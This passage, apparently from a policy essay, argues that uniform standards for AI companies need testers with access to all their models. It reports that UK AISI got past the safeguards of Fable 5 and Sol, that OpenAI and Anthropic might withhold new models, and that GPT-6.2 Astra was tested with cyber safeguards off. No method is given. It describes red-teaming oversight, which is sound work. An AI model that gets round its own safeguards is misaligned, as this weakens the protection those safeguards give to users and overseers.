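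Holding companies to the same standard also requires testers who can examine all of their models. UK AISI got past the safeguards of both Fable 5 and Sol, but in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might not give UK AISI access to new models. UK AISI did publish tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, though with the cyber safeguards switched off.
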